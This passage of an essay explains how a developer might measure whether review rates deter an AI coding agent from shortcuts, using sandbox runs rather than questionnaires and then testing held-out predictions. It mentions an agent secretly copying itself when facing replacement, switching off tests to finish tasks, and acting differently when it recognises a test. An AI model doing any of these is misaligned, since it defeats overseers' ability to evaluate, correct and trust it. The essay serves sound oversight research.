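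One example is a questionnaire that tells a model it is about to be replaced and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead see things like colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about a new model, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files. Nobody would ask it a yes-or-no question about copying itself. It would have to notice the opportunity, work out the steps and carry them out, and its earlier actions would change what it saw next.

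The coding agent's work differs from a questionnaire in the same ways. A question about shortcuts mentions the review rate and the misconduct together. At work, the notice giving the review rate is one line in long instructions, and switching off a test may look like an ordinary step towards finishing the task.

Models also often change their answers when only the wording changes. If a model gives two different answers about the same situation, at least one is a wrong prediction of its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite more direct evidence, including work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models often carried out harmful requests as agents after refusing them in conversation.

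Much of their other evidence is less direct. It shows that agents have greater abilities or are easier to misuse, which does not prove that a model's answers about shortcuts are wrong. They call their evidence preliminary and the question empirically open. The developer can ask its own model about each review rate and compare the answers with the sandbox results. If the answers correctly predict how behaviour changes for several models, they could help the developer choose which rules to test, but they would still be a poor substitute for the runs at 25 per cent.

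### How AI agents differ from people as subjects

A developer can start identical copies of a model from the same point and give each a different notice about the review rule, so any differences beyond chance come from the notice. An experimenter studying people has to compare different people, or the same person at different times, because no one can live through the same month under two review rules.

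Resetting the model also avoids problems in the income tax experiments. A reset copy does not remember earlier trials, and it has no reason to put off shortcuts until the trial ends unless its instructions suggest that the rule is temporary. The developer can test dozens of review rates in a day, including ones it would never adopt.

These advantages have limits:

- Thousands of copies are still one model. They give a precise estimate of its behaviour but say little about other models. Repeating the same 40 tasks 100 times also gives less information about new tasks than 4,000 different ones would.
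- A reset removes experience that the deployed agent may have. If it keeps notes between tasks, it could learn how often reviewers actually check. The sandbox should then use long sequences of tasks, with real reviews at the stated rate.
- The agent may recognise the sandbox as a test, and it may respond differently to review in work it thinks is real.
- The developer may replace the model within months. Its successor may have different goals and beliefs, even if it scores better on every benchmark.

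### Reading the held-out result

Before looking at the results for 25 per cent, the developer should write down what would count against the fitted model. With 4,000 separate tasks at every rate, sampling error allows a result between about 12 and 20 per cent if the model is right. For the straight line, the range is about 3 to 13 per cent. The possible results have different meanings:

- **About 16 per cent** supports the fitted model, at least for this kind of task.
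- **About 8 per cent** suggests that the agent mistakes the review rate for the chance of discovery, or that discovery matters to it in some other way.
- **About 27 per cent**, the same as at 10 per cent review, means that the higher number had no further effect. The agent may be responding to the mention of frequent review without weighing how frequent it is.
- **More than 27 per cent** contradicts both explanations. The notice may be drawing the agent's attention to the shortcut.

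The developer should also make the comparison separately for each kind of task, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. If the model fails, the developer may revise it, but then needs to test the revised model on a new held-out rate or task length, because the old result helped shape the revision.

Suppose the result is 17 per cent. The model has passed, and the developer can now predict the rate of shortcuts in real work, where they are rarer because fewer tasks are tempting than in the sandbox. Suppose also that reviewers currently find a shortcut in 6 per cent of the changes they read. If the agent responds to temptation in the same way in both settings, shortcuts should fall by the same proportion. In the sandbox they fell from 33 to 17 per cent, or by about half, so the prediction for real work is about 3 per cent.

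This prediction applies to the current model, with the new rate stated in its instructions and no retraining. The developer can test it by adopting the 25 per cent rate on a random selection of projects. If reviewers still find shortcuts in about 6 per cent of the changes in those projects, the model fitted to the sandbox data does not reliably predict behaviour in real work, even if it predicted the held-out rate well.

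The developer can repeat the sandbox runs on a successor model, at review rates of 5 and 25 per cent, before relying on the old estimates. If the successor takes shortcuts in 16 per cent of tasks at the lower rate and 8 per cent at the higher one, it is less inclined to take them than its predecessor, but more review reduces them by much the same proportion. If the figures are 16 and 15 per cent, more review barely deters it, and the developer needs a new prediction.
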